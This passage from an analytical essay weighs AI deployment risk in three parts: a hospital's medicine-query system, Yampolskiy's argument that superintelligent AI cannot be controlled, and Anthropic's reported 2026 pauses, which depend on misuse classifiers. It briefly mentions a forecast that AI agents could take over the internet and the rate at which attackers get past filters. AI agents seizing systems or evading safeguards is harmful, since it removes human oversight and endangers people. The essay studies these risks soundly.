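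With a weight of 300, the decision changes at about 2.3 serious errors a day. The hospital's original test of 3,000 answers can't show whether the system is above or below that rate. The expected number of serious errors in the test is 0.3 in case A and 0.9 in case B, so the hospital could easily find none in either case. If it graded 60,000 answers and found 6 serious errors, the 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 2.2 per 10,000, with its upper end just below the threshold. At two minutes an answer, the grading would take 2,000 hours, more than a year of work for one pharmacist.

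Changing the system may take less work than measuring it so precisely. Suppose that in case B two of the three serious errors concern a few very dangerous medicines, which account for 300 queries a day. If pharmacists answer those queries themselves and make no serious errors, one serious error a day remains and the weighted harm falls to about 443. The hospital can then use the system for the other queries. Answering the 300 queries takes about 15 hours of pharmacists' time a day, on top of the reviewing they already do.

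The decision to deploy depends as much on the benchmark as on the system. If pharmacists already answered every query and made 24 minor errors, 6 moderate errors and no serious ones a day, the weighted harm would be 84. The system would then be worse even in case A, and only a large benefit of another kind could justify it. For the audit to be fair, graders should judge answers from people and from the system by the same rules, without knowing which is which.

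Slow answers also do harm. Leaving speed aside, the system in case B does 193 points more harm a day than present practice, so the hospital would still switch it on if faster answers prevented more harm than that. Slow answers would have to cause a lot of suffering for this to happen, and the hospital should measure that suffering before relying on it.

### The argument that any error is too much

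The hospital can compare harms this way because it survives its mistakes and can correct them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks this reasoning fails for the most powerful AI. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that AI can at best be made safer, never 100% safe. He thinks this isn't enough when human extinction is possible, because "there is no such thing as partial safety" for such risks.

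He addresses the hardest case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, because he expects technology to force people to face it eventually. He accepts that a simple tic-tac-toe program can be verified and is completely safe. So even if he is right, his conclusion doesn't cover a dose system, whose worst error kills a patient but leaves other people alive to switch it off.

Repeated exposure makes his argument stronger than it first appears, because any constant risk, however small, makes disaster almost certain over a long enough period. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, for example, comes to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

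The result is different if the risk falls fast enough. A risk of 1% in the first year that halves every year adds up to less than 2% over the whole future. So a positive risk doesn't by itself doom humanity, but anyone who accepts one has to explain why it will keep shrinking. The risk might well grow instead, because systems are becoming more capable every year.

Yampolskiy's case is also stronger because extinction is irreversible. Aviation regulators could derive their targets from accidents because most people survived to study them, but nobody will ever have a record of human extinctions from which to estimate a rate. The strictest aviation target, one catastrophe in a billion hours, would also be far too lax here. That rate is about one catastrophe in 114,000 years, but if each one killed all 8 billion people alive, the expected toll would be about 70,000 deaths a year, without counting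 future generations.

The demand for zero risk fails because no available choice meets it. Humanity could die out even without AI, for example from an asteroid or a pandemic, and AI might help prevent that.

Yampolskiy's side can reasonably answer that humans have survived natural hazards for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. By the rule of three, the natural risk of extinction is then probably below 1 in 1,000 per century, although only survivors can observe such a record. If that is right, protection against asteroids is a weak reason to accept even a 1% risk from AI, because people could wait until AI was safer. Human-made dangers, such as engineered diseases, have no such long record. The comparison may favour waiting, but it depends on one risk being larger than the other, so showing that the risk from AI is above zero would not be enough.

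The theorems don't provide the probability needed for this comparison, since they are compatible with a yearly risk of either 1% or one in a billion billion. Estimates have to come from how AI systems behave and from forecasts of what they will be able to do.

Yampolskiy himself quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, warning against hasty claims of impossibility. The claim that nobody can build a safe AI covers every possible design, so one counterexample would refute it.

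Yampolskiy's best argument is that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable, even in principle, although almost all safety research assumes that it is. This argument doesn't depend on a theorem, and it is a strong reason to make developers produce evidence of safety before they build something that could kill everyone. No technology could meet a standard of zero risk. If the standard is a very low and falling risk, Yampolskiy and his critics disagree about what rate to tolerate and how anyone could demonstrate it, and a proof that errors exist can't settle either question.

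He also expects society to reject machines that make mistakes, even if they make fewer than people do. Waymo's driverless taxis are a partial counterexample, since they remain in service despite their crashes. But this is weak evidence of how people would react to a machine that endangered everyone.

### What the release limits of 2026 rested on

By late 2026 at least one leading developer, Amodei's company Anthropic, was holding back its own models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei agrees with Yampolskiy that nobody can reduce the risks "to precisely zero", but thinks the right choices can make them very small.

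Anthropic took several separate steps, which some news reports conflated. One applies to training and lasts six weeks. Another pauses releases for no fixed length, until the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, have improved. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) mistakenly describes a six-week delay of a model's release.

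| Decision | Stated reason | What the reason rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause general release of new frontier models | The misuse classifiers fell short of the standard for more capable models | A finding about the classifiers, and a judgement about what future models require |
| Limit one model's use inside the company | Testing was still going on, and monitoring needed strengthening | Incomplete measurement |
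| Delay training of the next model by at least six weeks | Time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment | Precaution, without any incident |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | A first step towards a limit on how fast AI improves itself | A forecast |

None of these reasons is a theorem. The reason for the release pause comes closest to a measurement. In the passage CyberScoop quotes, Amodei writes of the classifiers that "we found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He doesn't give the share of harmful requests they miss or the share Anthropic would tolerate, so outsiders can't judge from it how far the classifiers fall short or when the pause should end.

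The standard has to depend on the model, because the expected loss from attackers grows with both σ, their chance of getting past the filter, and λ, the harm that follows. If a new model lets an attacker do ten times as much damage, the filter has to cut σ to a tenth to keep the expected loss the same. A filter that was good enough for last year's model can therefore be inadequate for the next one, even if σ hasn't changed. Anthropic can measure σ by attacking its own filter, but it largely has to forecast λ for a model that the public has never used.

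Anthropic's pause can end when the classifiers reach the standard, whereas a pause based on the impossibility theorems could never end, because the theorems would still hold however much the filters improved. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants a similar condition in law, which would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

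The six-week training delay rests on weaker evidence. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. It could still be reasonable, since a developer that waited for an incident might wait too long. But without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell whether six weeks is too short or too long.

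The wider case for slowing down rests on an observed event and a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's earlier essay of the same title, Downes (2026) identifies the event as OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote this in September 2026, so readers can check the forecast against events by September 2027. Downes doubts that the proposed measures address the risk, and quotes Anthropic's statement that a pause by one laboratory alone would only "change who the front-runner is".

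Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks such a slowdown would probably also require an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work will be enough for later ones. Both objections are about how hard it will be to control future systems, which Anthropic's tests of its current classifiers can't settle.
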